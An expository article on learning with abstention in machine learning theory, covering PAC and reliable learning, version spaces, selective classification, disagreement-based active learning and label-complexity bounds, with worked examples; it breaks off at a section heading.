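# Learning with abstention: when a reliable learner must ask before it acts, and how many labels this costs

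## What it means for a learner to abstain or to ask

Learning with abstention is the part of machine learning theory that studies learners that may answer "I don't know" (written ⊥), whereas an ordinary learner must give a prediction for every input. In many versions of the problem, a learner that abstains can then ask a supervisor for the right answer. Theorists want to know when such a learner should abstain, how often it has to, and how many answers it must collect from the supervisor before it can work alone. The usual motivating examples come from medicine and driving. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes a doctor who should withhold a diagnosis when the symptoms are outside her knowledge, and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver in weather its training did not cover.

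An input is whatever the learner has to judge, such as a list of symptoms or a photograph. Its label is the correct answer, in the simplest problems just "yes" or "no". The learner starts from a hypothesis class, the set of rules it considers possible. A problem is realizable when the true rule lies in that class and the labels contain no noise. This is a strong assumption, and real data often break it, but a learner needs some regularity. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that if a fresh coin toss decided every label, past examples would not help a learner predict the next label.

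A simple hypothesis class illustrates most of the ideas. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and an unknown cut-off *a* determines their labels. Inputs below *a* are labelled "no", and the rest are labelled "yes". For example, the inputs might be temperatures on some scale, with "yes" meaning that a component fails. Each possible value of *a* is one hypothesis. Suppose the learner has seen a "no" at 0.3 and a "yes" at 0.7. Its version space is the set of cut-offs that agree with both labels, which are those above 0.3 and no higher than 0.7. All of them give "no" at 0.2 and "yes" at 0.9, so the learner can answer there with certainty, provided the problem is realizable. They give different answers for inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, which form the region of disagreement.

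### Probably approximately correct

The field's usual standard of success goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). In its modern form, inputs arrive independently from one fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know. The learner receives some labeled inputs and outputs a rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule must have an error rate of at most ε on fresh inputs from the same distribution. The rule is then probably (δ) approximately (ε) correct, or PAC for short. Servedio explains that the definition needs ε because some inputs are so rare that a learner might have to see nearly everything before it met them, and δ because any random sample can be unrepresentative by bad luck.

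*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a sufficient number of examples for a finite hypothesis class. A hypothesis whose true error rate exceeds ε agrees with *m* random labelled examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−ε*m*). Summing over all |H| hypotheses in the class, the chance that any hypothesis with error above ε agrees with every example is at most |H|·e^(−ε*m*), which falls to δ once *m* reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, 991 examples are enough, so with probability at least 95%, every hypothesis that fits them all has a true error rate of at most 1%.

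The standard leaves the remaining errors unmarked. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the example of a learner that has to work out what "medium build" means for men. The true rule, unknown to the learner, is a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner looks at randomly chosen men and predicts the smallest rectangle of weights and heights that encloses everyone labelled "medium build". By the paper's bound of (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) examples, 351 men are enough for an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. But the learned rectangle always lies inside the true one, so a man of 151 pounds may get a wrong "no". Whoever relies on the answers can't distinguish it from the correct "no" that a man of 300 pounds gets.

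Under Valiant's first definition, the learned program could never answer "yes" wrongly, but it could answer "no" on a small fraction of the true cases. He treated errors in both directions as a variant. The one-sided guarantee helps where only a false "yes" does damage. A reliable learner must meet a harder requirement, because neither its "yes" nor its "no" can ever be wrong when it does not abstain.

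### Guessing, abstaining and asking

The cut-off learner described earlier has learned that the label is "no" at 0.3 and "yes" at 0.7. Given the input 0.5, it can guess, but the guess may be wrong. If someone then reveals the right label, the learner learns from it, but only after the wrong guess has done any harm.

The learner can abstain. This rules out a wrong answer, and it is safe as long as doing nothing is harmless, which is true of a program that sorts X-rays for a radiologist but less obviously true of a car at speed. However, the task stays undone and the learner gains no information, so if 0.5 comes back tomorrow, it will know no more than it does today. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models an agent that either commits to an action, whose reward may be arbitrarily bad, or abstains for a certain reward of zero. The agent observes only the reward of what it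 chose, so when it abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have brought.

Or it can query, which means asking the supervisor for the label of 0.5. A "yes" narrows the region of disagreement to the inputs between 0.3 and 0.5, and a "no" narrows it to those between 0.5 and 0.7. The query uses one label, but the learner avoids the error, the task gets done and future inputs become easier. The effort needed to get a label varies a good deal. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) notes that a label may require a human annotator, an expert assessment or a diagnostic procedure, and that even then the annotator may decline an ambiguous case or the expert may find the information insufficient. The basic models assume that the supervisor always replies.

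The symbol ⊥ covers both abstaining and querying in the literature, which makes results harder to compare than they look:

- In the work of Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, the learner outputs a finished program that may answer "I don't know", and no label follows.
- For Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, every ⊥ brings an observation of the right output, so every ⊥ is a query.
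- Goel and colleagues let the learner see the label after each round, whether it answered or not.
- Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, also studies a version in which the learner sees the label only when it does answer, so that abstaining costs it information.

A bound on "the number of abstentions" can limit the number of labels requested in one paper and the number of inputs left unanswered in another. Some algorithms decide separately whether to abstain and whether to request a label. The algorithm in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) has a classifier that outputs 0, 1 or ⊥ (abstain), and a separate function that determines whether to request the label for each input.

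A learner that can abstain or ask must trade off errors, coverage and labels. Coverage is the share of inputs that the learner answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. Suppose a learner receives 1,000 inputs, answers 900 and gets 9 of these wrong. Its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 1%. If it sends the other 100 inputs to a supervisor, it also makes 100 queries. A learner can easily perfect any one of the three by neglecting the others. Rivest and Sloan note that a learner can be perfectly reliable without looking at a single example if it always answers "I don't know". A learner that queries every input also makes no errors, but it remains useless without its supervisor.

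### Measuring how rich a hypothesis class is

How many examples a learner needs depends on how flexible its hypothesis class is. The number of hypotheses is a poor guide to flexibility, since the class of cut-offs is infinite but very simple. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if, for every way of labelling its inputs "yes" or "no", some hypothesis produces exactly those labels. Cut-offs shatter any single point strictly between 0 and 1, because *a* can lie on either side of it. They shatter no pair, because no cut-off labels the lower point "yes" and the higher point "no", so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, and the upright rectangles of the "medium build" example have a VC dimension of 4. Blumer and colleagues proved that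 a class is learnable to the PAC standard exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

That theorem relies on random inputs. When an adversary picks the inputs, the Littlestone dimension applies instead, and it can be understood as a game. In each round the adversary presents an input, the learner predicts a label, and the adversary declares the prediction wrong. The adversary's only constraint is that some hypothesis in the class must still fit all the labels so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can be sure to force. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that it is also exactly the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes in the worst case.

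For cut-offs on a continuous interval, this number is infinite. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) gives an argument using midpoints. The adversary starts with the input 1/2. If the learner predicts "yes", the adversary replies "no", which leaves only the cut-offs above 1/2, and the next input is 3/4. If the learner predicts "no", the adversary replies "yes", and the next input is 1/4. Every remaining interval has a midpoint, so the adversary can contradict the learner forever, and some cut-off will always fit the replies so far. Random inputs are far easier for the learner, because they seldom fall in the remaining interval once it is small.

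The mistake bound is infinite only if cut-offs can be perfectly precise. In a finite class, a learner that follows the majority of its version space rules out at least half of that space with each mistake, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. With 1,024 possible cut-offs, it makes at most ten.

### Regret and Markov decision processes

When labels are noisy or the true rule lies outside the class, even the best hypothesis makes mistakes, so a plain count of the learner's mistakes includes some it could not have avoided. Regret instead measures the gap between the learner's total result and that of a reference, usually the best fixed hypothesis in the class. If the best cut-off makes 50 mistakes over 1,000 inputs and the learner makes 80, its regret is 30. In a realizable problem, the best hypothesis makes no mistakes, so regret equals the learner's number of mistakes. Theorists usually aim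 for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, the average falls from 1% to 0.1%.

Some work compares the agent with a mentor, a person who shows it the action they would take. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) defines regret as the mentor's expected reward minus the agent's, starting from the same state. It also requires the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that its rate of queries must go to zero over time.

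States and rewards are terms from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent whose actions have consequences. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. In this setting, the unknown cut-off could be the temperature at which a vessel cracks. An agent controls the vessel's temperature and receives more reward the hotter it runs, but does not know the cracking temperature. If it overheats the vessel, the vessel stays cracked in every later step, whereas a classifier that errs at 0.5 still gets its next input as usual.

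Liaw and Plaut observe that theory for such processes typically avoids the difficulty by assuming either that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can get from any state to any other. Neither assumption holds for the vessel. An error that no later action can repair is an irreversible mistake, also called a "trap" or a "catastrophe". Sublinear regret gives little protection against such mistakes, because average regret can go to zero while the total damage keeps growing.

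### Where the idea arose

Chow introduced the option to decline into pattern recognition in 1957. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for rejecting an input, which is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely label is too low, and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. The rule assumes that the relevant probabilities are known, and it rejects an input because the input itself is ambiguous. Rivest and Sloan brought "I don't know" into Valiant's framework in 1988. In their setting the input has a definite label, and the learner declines because the examples so far don't determine it.

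Twenty years later Li and colleagues coined the name "knows what it knows", or KWIK, for learners that must be accurate whenever they answer and may output ⊥ only a limited number of times. They drew on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, where several exploration algorithms already tracked which parts of the environment they had measured well.

Some research studies agents that can ask a mentor for help when mistakes may be irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) aim for more than sublinear regret. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run should approach the mentor's, while its queries become rare. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that reasons from a broad prior over possible environments and returns control to a trusted mentor when its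 uncertainty makes further optimisation risky. Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor because one human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical. They study what an agent can learn safely when its only alternative to acting is to do nothing.

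## When a learner that may never be wrong has to abstain

A learner that must never give a wrong answer has to know, for each new input, whether it can answer safely. In a realizable problem, it can use the version space to answer as often as it safely can. The version space is the set of hypotheses that fit every label seen so far. Mitchell introduced it in 1977, and *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) still defines it this way. A reliable learner can answer every input on which all these hypotheses agree, and must abstain in the region of disagreement, where at least two of them differ.

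### Answering only where all survivors agree

Outside the region of disagreement, the learner's answers are right because in a realizable problem the true rule fits every label, so it always belongs to the version space. If all the hypotheses there give the same answer to an input, the true rule gives that answer too, and the learner does not need to know which hypothesis is the true one. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) call this the unanimity principle in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. They point out that it holds even if the training examples are unrepresentative or an adversary picked them.

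Inside the region, any answer could be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) prove this in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* by constructing a case where the learner's answer is wrong. Suppose the cut-off learner has seen "no" at 0.3 and then "yes" at 0.7, and answers "yes" at 0.5. Suppose also that the true cut-off is 0.6 and that only three inputs occur: 0.3 and 0.7 with a probability of 45% each, and 0.5 with a probability of 10%. With a probability of 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, the learner's two examples are 0.3 followed by 0.7, with the same labels as before, so it answers "yes" at 0.5 and is wrong on 10% of all inputs. If it answered "no" instead, it would be wrong in the same way when the true cut-off is 0.4.

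The construction works for any sample and any input on which two survivors disagree, so no learner that is guaranteed not to err can have higher coverage than one that answers exactly where all survivors agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener contrast this with the usual practice of abstaining when a confidence score is low. A classifier can give an input a high score even when another hypothesis, equally consistent with the data, gives the opposite answer.

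The version space is often infinite, so the learner can't check its members one by one. For linear classifiers, which separate "yes" from "no" with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener use two tests instead. The learner adds the new input to its examples with the label "yes" and checks whether some line still separates the two groups, then does the same with the label "no". If both attempts succeed, two classifiers in the version space disagree about the input, so the learner abstains. If only one succeeds, the learner predicts that label.

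### Reliable and probably useful learning

Rivest and Sloan defined a standard of success for this kind of caution, modelled on Valiant's. The learner receives ε, δ and random labelled examples, and must output in polynomial time a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The program must be reliable, meaning that whenever it answers "yes" or "no", it is correct, whatever the input. It must also be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ it answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the examples.

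The usefulness condition excludes programs that always abstain, but it has to hold only with high probability, because an unlucky sample may give the learner little information. The program may then abstain too often to be useful, but it still never makes a wrong prediction, whereas an unlucky sample can lead a PAC learner to predict wrongly.

A program that meets this standard can be turned into a PAC learner by replacing every "I don't know" with a guess. Its error rate is then at most ε whenever the program is useful. Reliable learning is therefore at least as hard as PAC learning. Rivest and Sloan wanted to learn arbitrary Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates that compute one yes-or-no answer from a list of yes-or-no attributes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all circuits of moderate size from examples, even to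 the PAC standard.

### A teacher who gives one lesson per gate

Rivest and Sloan's way round this obstacle is a teacher who breaks the rule into small subconcepts and teaches them in order. Their example is a simplified version of the US tax definition of a "dependent". There are seven attributes, and the teacher breaks the definition into seven lines:

1. I provide more than half of the person's support, and the person has not filed a joint return.
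2. The person is my child or my parent.
3. The person is under 19 or in college.
4. The person's income is below $1,900, and line 2 holds.
5. The person is my child, and line 3 holds.
6. Line 4 or line 5 holds.
7. Line 1 and line 6 hold, so the person is my dependent.

Each line joins two items with "and" or "or", and either item may be negated. The learner is given this form but not which items each line joins. Line 1 has 21 possible pairs of attributes, and each pair allows eight formulas, which makes 168 candidates. Line 7 can also use the six earlier lines, which raises the number to 624. These lists are short enough to store in full. In each lesson, the learner collects labeled examples for the current line and keeps every candidate that fits them all. These candidates form a small version space.

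Suppose the sample for line 3 contains nobody over 18 who is in college. The true formula, "under 19 or in college", fits the labels. So does "under 19 and not my parent", because nobody under 19 is the taxpayer's parent. The two formulas give different values for a 20-year-old college student, so the learner can't determine the value of line 3 for such a person.

This causes a difficulty in later lessons, where the teacher supplies the seven attributes and a label for the current line, but the learner has to compute the values of earlier lines itself. If it used a wrong value for line 3 while learning line 5, it might reject the correct formula for line 5, and the guarantee would be lost. It therefore discards every example on which the formulas in any of its earlier lists disagree. On the remaining examples, all the earlier values are certain to be right, so the correct formula for the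 new line always survives.

The finished program works through the lists in order. If all the formulas in a list give the same value, it records that value and moves on. At the first list whose formulas disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and halts. Rivest and Sloan give an example of an input it may decline: an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. Because the program halts at a particular list, the learner can identify which subconcept caused the trouble and ask the teacher for more examples of it.

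The learner needs enough examples for whole lists to agree, which takes more than finding one good formula. *Computational Learning Theory*, Sloan's (1989) doctoral thesis, gives the calculation. With *l* lines and at most *K* candidates per line, every survivor must be wrong on at most a share ε/(*lK*) of inputs. The survivors on each list then disagree on at most ε/*l* of inputs, and the *l* lists together on at most ε. Each lesson needs (*lK*/ε)·(ln *K* + ln(*l*/δ)) examples that pass the filter. For the tax rule, with ε = 10% and δ = 5%, that is about 497,000 per lesson, although seven yes-or-no attributes allow only 128 different inputs. The bound becomes useful for larger problems, because it grows polynomially with the number of attributes and lines, while the number of possible inputs doubles with every attribute. If too few examples pass the filter, the learner outputs a program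 that always answers "I don't know", so it stays reliable even when a lesson fails.

The procedure abstains more often than it has to. A 20-year-old student who has filed a joint return fails line 1 and so cannot be a dependent, whichever formula for line 3 is correct, but the program still halts at line 3. A learner that compared the final answers of all surviving combinations of formulas could answer "no", but it would have to consider a far larger set.

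### Where reliability costs too much

Learners usually have no teacher who divides up the problem for them. Kivinen (1992) showed in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory* that without such a teacher, no finite number of examples is enough to learn even rules as simple as rectangles reliably and usefully. The "medium build" rule was a rectangle, and 351 examples were enough to meet the PAC standard for it at ε = δ = 5%.

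An example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a machine has two settings, each between 0 and 1, and the safe combinations form an axis-aligned rectangle. Half of all inputs are (0, 0), which is safe. The other half are spread evenly along the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and all of these are unsafe. The learner has seen that (0, 0) is safe and that (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) are unsafe. It now receives (0.4, 0.6).

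The rectangle with corners at (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.6) contains the new point but none of the three unsafe points, because each of those exceeds the rectangle's upper limit in one of the settings. This rectangle fits every label and makes the new point safe, while a tiny rectangle around (0, 0) also fits every label and makes it unsafe, so the learner has to abstain. Further labels do not help, because the same construction works for every point on the line that the learner has not already seen, and exact repeats have probability zero. The learner therefore abstains on half of all inputs forever. This problem would not arise with a single setting. If 0 is safe and 0.3 is unsafe, no interval that fits those labels can make 0.4 safe. With two settings, an "unsafe" label settles only those points that are at least as high in both.

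An ordinary learner that predicts the smallest rectangle around the safe points gets all of these inputs right, but the labels do not prove its predictions correct. Rounding the settings makes the number of examples needed finite, but it is still large. If the line has 1,000 possible points, a reliable learner needs about 4,600 examples before its expected abstention rate falls to 5%. With a million points, it needs about 4.6 million. The PAC figure is 351 in both cases.

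Kivinen found a similar problem with monotone conjunctions, rules that give "yes" when every attribute on some list is present. For example, a diagnosis might require a fever, a cough and a rash. Suppose there are 40 possible symptoms and each patient has exactly 20 of them, with all combinations equally likely. The true rule requires all 40, so every patient gets the label "no". For any new combination, the rule that lists exactly those 20 symptoms gives "yes" for that combination and "no" for all the others. Each label therefore settles only one of about 138 billion combinations. To abstain on at most 5% of patients, the learner must have seen 95% of the combinations. For a PAC learner, 615 examples are enough to choose among the 2⁴⁰ possible conjunctions at ε = δ = 5%. Kivinen proved that no number of examples polynomial in the number of attributes is enough for reliable learning of this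 class, and that reliable learning still takes many examples under a uniform distribution.

Linear classifiers can fail just as badly. El-Yaniv and Wiener place all inputs on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, with the true dividing line between them. However many examples the learner has seen, it can be certain only about points inside two polygons, each formed by the seen points on one arc. Any new point on either arc lies outside both polygons, so coverage is zero.

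In all these cases, some rule in the class has a very large number of other rules that each differ from it on a single input. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, states the general result using the star number. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some rule in the class has, for each input in the set, another rule that disagrees with it on that input and on no other in the set. Cut-offs have a star number of 2, whereas rectangles have an infinite one. Jiang's lower bound implies that when the star number is infinite, the average rate of abstention in the worst case never falls below 1/(2*e*), or about 18%, no matter how many examples the learner has. This is because errors are banned absolutely. If an error carries a finite penalty instead, the cost for conjunctions and rectangles grows only polynomially with the number of attributes or dimensions.

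Researchers had largely abandoned the model by the early 1990s because of these results, and El-Yaniv and Wiener later revived it under the name "perfect selective classification", according to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2020). Worst-case distributions such as the two arcs may be rare in practice. The same paper shows that for linear classifiers on well-behaved distributions, the learner needs far fewer queries if it can also ask which of two inputs lies further towards the "yes" side.

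### When the true rule is outside the class

All of these guarantees assume that the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class. Suppose that the component in the cut-off example fails only at temperatures between 0.6 and 0.9. The learner considers only cut-offs, and it sees "no" at 0.3 and "yes" at 0.7. Every surviving cut-off gives "yes" at 0.95, so the learner wrongly answers "yes". The survivors agree because they are all cut-offs, which is no evidence of how the component behaves at 0.95. Sloan states the condition explicitly, writing that agreement reveals the right value "if the set is guaranteed to contain the correct function".

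The learner may get no warning that its class is wrong. A "no" at 0.95 would prove it by emptying the version space, but if such temperatures are rare, the learner may give many wrong answers before it sees one of their labels. High coverage doesn't show that the class contains the true rule, because narrow classes produce the most agreement. A learner whose class has a single hypothesis never abstains, however bad that hypothesis is. The class of all possible rules is sure to contain the true one, but the rules that fit the labels so far disagree on every input the learner has not already seen. To have both safety and coverage, a learner must know something about the true rule in advance, because it cannot get that knowledge from the labels alone.

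In Rivest and Sloan's scheme, the learner knows that the true formula is on each list because the teacher has chosen subconcepts that a single gate can express. This makes the assumption credible, but the teacher must already understand the rule well enough to break it into such subconcepts.

Khani and colleagues rely on a wider class. Adding hypotheses can shrink, but never enlarge, the set of inputs on which all hypotheses consistent with the training data agree. A wider class can therefore reduce coverage but does not introduce errors, and it may add the true rule. They tested the idea on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography that a program must translate into formal database queries. Each of their hypotheses maps every word to a collection of query terms and adds these up over the sentence. Given translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", such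 a learner can work out "area of Ohio" by adding the last two and subtracting the first, whichever consistent hypothesis is true.

English does not really work like this. "Largest" means longest when it describes a river and biggest when it describes a city, so Khani and colleagues used pairs of words as their units. They also allowed words to subtract query terms, which fitted the data better, and removed training examples that their best-fitting hypothesis could not reproduce exactly. After 600 training questions, the system gave complete translations for 59% of the 280 test questions and made no errors. The best existing system at the time had a precision and recall of 91.1%, without any guarantee. It is encouraging that the answers were right even though the assumptions were false. However, 59% of 280 is only about 165 answers, and a system with a true error rate of 1.8% would answer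 that many without a mistake about one time in twenty. The researchers had also adjusted the hypothesis class and the training data to fit each other, so the result does not show how well the method would work with an untuned class.

Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, accept that the class may not contain a correct hypothesis, and give a weaker guarantee. Their learner keeps every hypothesis whose error rate on the training examples is within a margin of the lowest, rather than discarding a hypothesis for one mismatch, and answers only where all the kept hypotheses agree. The margin is wide enough that, with high probability, they include the hypothesis with the lowest true error rate in the class, in which case every answer the learner gives matches that hypothesis's answer. The margin can be very wide. For cut-offs, with 10,000 examples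 and δ = 5%, their formula gives about 21 percentage points, so the learner keeps many poor hypotheses and abstains often.

If a class does not contain the true rule, even its best hypothesis can be wrong. When the component's temperatures are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best cut-off is 0.6, which is wrong on the 10% of inputs above 0.9. Given enough examples, Wiener and El-Yaniv's learner would follow this cut-off and answer "yes" at 0.95 instead of abstaining, although the component does not fail there.

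## How many labels it takes to shrink the region of abstention

A reliable learner can answer more inputs only when new labels shrink its region of disagreement. The number of labels this takes depends heavily on whether the inputs to label are chosen at random or by the learner. If the cut-off problem is realizable and its inputs are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, then after *n* random labels the learner abstains between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" it has seen. The *n* inputs divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps with an average length of 1/(*n* + 1), so the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" each lie about that far from the true cut-off. The region of disagreement therefore has an expected length of about 2/(*n* + 1), and an abstention rate of 2% takes 99 labels.

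A learner that can choose its inputs needs far fewer labels because it can use binary search. It queries the midpoint of the region, and either answer halves the region. Six queries reduce it to 1/64 of its original size, or about 1.6%. To reach 0.1%, the learner needs 1,999 random labels but only ten chosen ones.

Active learning methods choose which labels to request, but they can rarely query every conceivable input, because the midpoint between two patients may not be a possible patient. In the usual model, the learner has a pool of real, unlabeled inputs, which are often easy to collect, and we count only the labels it requests. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) describes binary search for such a pool. The learner sorts the inputs, queries both ends, and then repeatedly queries the middle of the stretch whose ends have different labels.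 This determines all *n* labels with at most log₂*n* + 2 queries, which is 12 for a pool of 1,000.

### Asking only where the surviving hypotheses disagree

If inputs arrive one at a time, the learner has to decide on the spot whether to request each label. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published the standard algorithm for this in 1994, and it goes by their initials, CAL. Its principle, according to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), is "never request a label that can be deduced from information already obtained". Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, write it as a short loop:

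1. Take the next input and check whether it lies in the region of disagreement.
2. If it does, request its label and discard every hypothesis that gives a different one.
3. If it does not, move on without requesting the label.

The learner loses no information by skipping labels in step 3. All the surviving hypotheses agree on those inputs, so their labels would not have eliminated any of them. After *m* inputs, the version space is the same as if the learner had seen all *m* labels.

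In the cut-off example, input number *t* falls in the region of disagreement with probability about 2/*t*. If the true cut-off is 0.5, the expected number of label requests is about 9 among the first 99 inputs and about 15 among the first 1,999. CAL therefore needs a few more labels than binary search, but it never has to construct its own inputs.

| Expected abstention rate | Labels, random inputs | Labels, CAL | Labels, binary search |
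|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99 | about 9, from 99 inputs | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1,999 | about 15, from 1,999 inputs | 10 |

The same addition works for any hypothesis class. CAL requests a label exactly when a reliable learner with the same information would abstain, so its expected number of requests is the sum of that learner's abstention rates after 0, 1, 2 and so on examples. If the abstention rate after *m* examples falls in proportion to 1/*m*, the sum grows only with the logarithm of *m*. Ten times as many inputs then add only a fixed number of requests, which theorists call an exponential saving.

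El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, used this relation to give a general reduction for realizable problems, in which any proof that coverage grows fast also proves exponential label savings. According to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), CAL saves exponentially many labels if and only if the coverage of perfect selective classification grows fast. For example, CAL requests the label of every input on the two circular arcs described earlier, where coverage stays at zero.

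### Coverage guarantees from the size of the class

In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved a coverage guarantee for finite classes that holds for any distribution. It applies to the consistent selective strategy, their name for the learner that answers exactly where all survivors agree. With probability at least 1 − δ, this learner abstains on at most a share (|H|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*m* of inputs after *m* random examples. If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, the number of inputs replaces |H|. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 5%, the bound guarantees an abstention rate of at most 1% after about 69,600 examples, whereas 991 were enough for a PAC error rate of 1%.

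The two figures differ because the proofs have to rule out different failures. A PAC learner can fail if a single bad hypothesis remains consistent with the labels. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the PAC bound contains ln|H|. A reliable learner abstains too often if the remaining hypotheses, taken together, disagree on too many inputs. There are 2^|H| possible sets of remaining hypotheses, so its bound contains |H|·ln 2.

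Some classes need that many examples, up to a constant factor. El-Yaniv and Wiener's proof uses a class in which each hypothesis gives "yes" on a single input. Suppose, for instance, that exactly one of 1,000 components is faulty. A "no" for one component rules out only one hypothesis. After 500 components have tested fine, any of the other 500 may be the faulty one, so the learner has to abstain on all of them. An ordinary learner that answers "no" for every component needs no labels and is wrong about one component in 1,000.

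For other classes, the guarantee is far too pessimistic. With 1,000 evenly spaced cut-offs, 199 random labels reduce the expected abstention rate to about 1%. A better guarantee must account for how the hypotheses disagree as well as how many there are.

### Compression sets and the disagreement coefficient

Cut-offs are easy because the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" give the learner all the information in a sample. El-Yaniv and Wiener define the version space compression set as the smallest part of a sample that leaves the same version space as the whole sample. For cut-offs, this set has at most two members. In the faulty component example, the set contains every component tested so far, until the learner finds the faulty one. In the two arcs example, it is always the entire sample.

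The size of this set bounds the abstention rate, by a symmetry argument. Take *m* + 1 random examples and set the last one aside. If the other *m* don't determine its label, they can't replace it, so it must belong to the compression set of all *m* + 1. Since every example is equally likely to come last, the expected abstention rate after *m* labels is at most the expected size of the compression set divided by *m* + 1. For cut-offs, this again gives 2/(*m* + 1).

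For linear classifiers, the members of the compression set are corners of the convex hulls of the "yes" and "no" examples, the tightest outlines without dents around each group. El-Yaniv and Wiener considered inputs drawn from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds of points). With *d* attributes, the expected number of corners grows only like (log *m*)^(*d*−1), and they derived an abstention rate that falls like (log *m*)^(*d*²)/*m*. This is fast for two attributes. For ten, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants, the formula falls below 100% only after about 10²⁸¹ examples. The symmetry argument reduces the exponent from 100 to 9, but reaching that point still takes about 25 trillion examples.

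The size of the compression set also controls how many labels CAL requests. Wiener and colleagues proved that the number of requests is at least the size of the largest compression set during the run, and exceeds it by at most logarithmic factors. Their upper bound is good evidence of how the number of requests grows, but its constants are too large for planning a labelling budget. For cut-offs, with a million inputs and δ = 5%, the bound is about 35,000 requests, while the expected number is about 27 when the cut-off is 0.5.

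An older measure is the disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007. Let Δ(*r*) be the probability that, on a random input, at least two of the hypotheses that differ from the true rule on at most a share *r* of inputs disagree. The coefficient θ(*r*₀) is the largest value of Δ(*r*)/*r* over all *r* above *r*₀, or 1 if that is larger. For evenly distributed inputs, the cut-offs within *r* of the true one disagree on a stretch of length 2*r*, so θ = 2. In the class of faulty components, any two hypotheses differ on only 2 inputs in 1,000, but on each of the 1,000 inputs some two hypotheses disagree, so θ = 1/0.002 = 500.

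Hanneke's bound on the number of labels CAL requests to reach a target error rate ε is proportional to the product of θ, the VC dimension and log(1/ε), apart from smaller factors. Wiener and colleagues showed that the coefficient θ and the compression set size are within a factor of the VC dimension of each other, up to logarithms, so either can serve in a proof. One important case is linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the centre of a sphere, with inputs spread uniformly over its surface. For small *r*₀, their coefficient is within a factor of four of π√*k*, where *k* is the number of attributes. With 100 attributes it is between 8 and 126, so both CAL and a reliable learner do well.

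Both measures depend on the distribution, and the coefficient can also change with the true rule. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) uses the star number, the measure behind Jiang's lower bound, to describe how many labels a class needs whatever the distribution. The star number is infinite for both lines in the plane and rectangles, so favourable results for those classes always need some assumption about the inputs.

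Recent work has extended these methods to harder kinds of feedback. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) gives the first label bound for an active learner that receives only positive labels and may get no feedback from a query. The bound contains θ² where CAL's contains θ, which matters little when θ is 2 but turns a factor of 100 into 10,000. It remains open whether the square is necessary. If a single common input returns no feedback, the learner may never find out its label.

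*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm for learning one rule that works on several distributions at once, such as patients from several hospitals. As a subroutine, the algorithm trains a reliable learner on a mixture of the distributions. Once this learner rarely abstains on one distribution, the algorithm drops that distribution from the mixture and continues with the rest. Abstention is a convenient signal because the algorithm can measure it on unlabeled inputs, whereas estimating an error rate requires labels.

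### Asking which of two inputs is more clearly a "yes"

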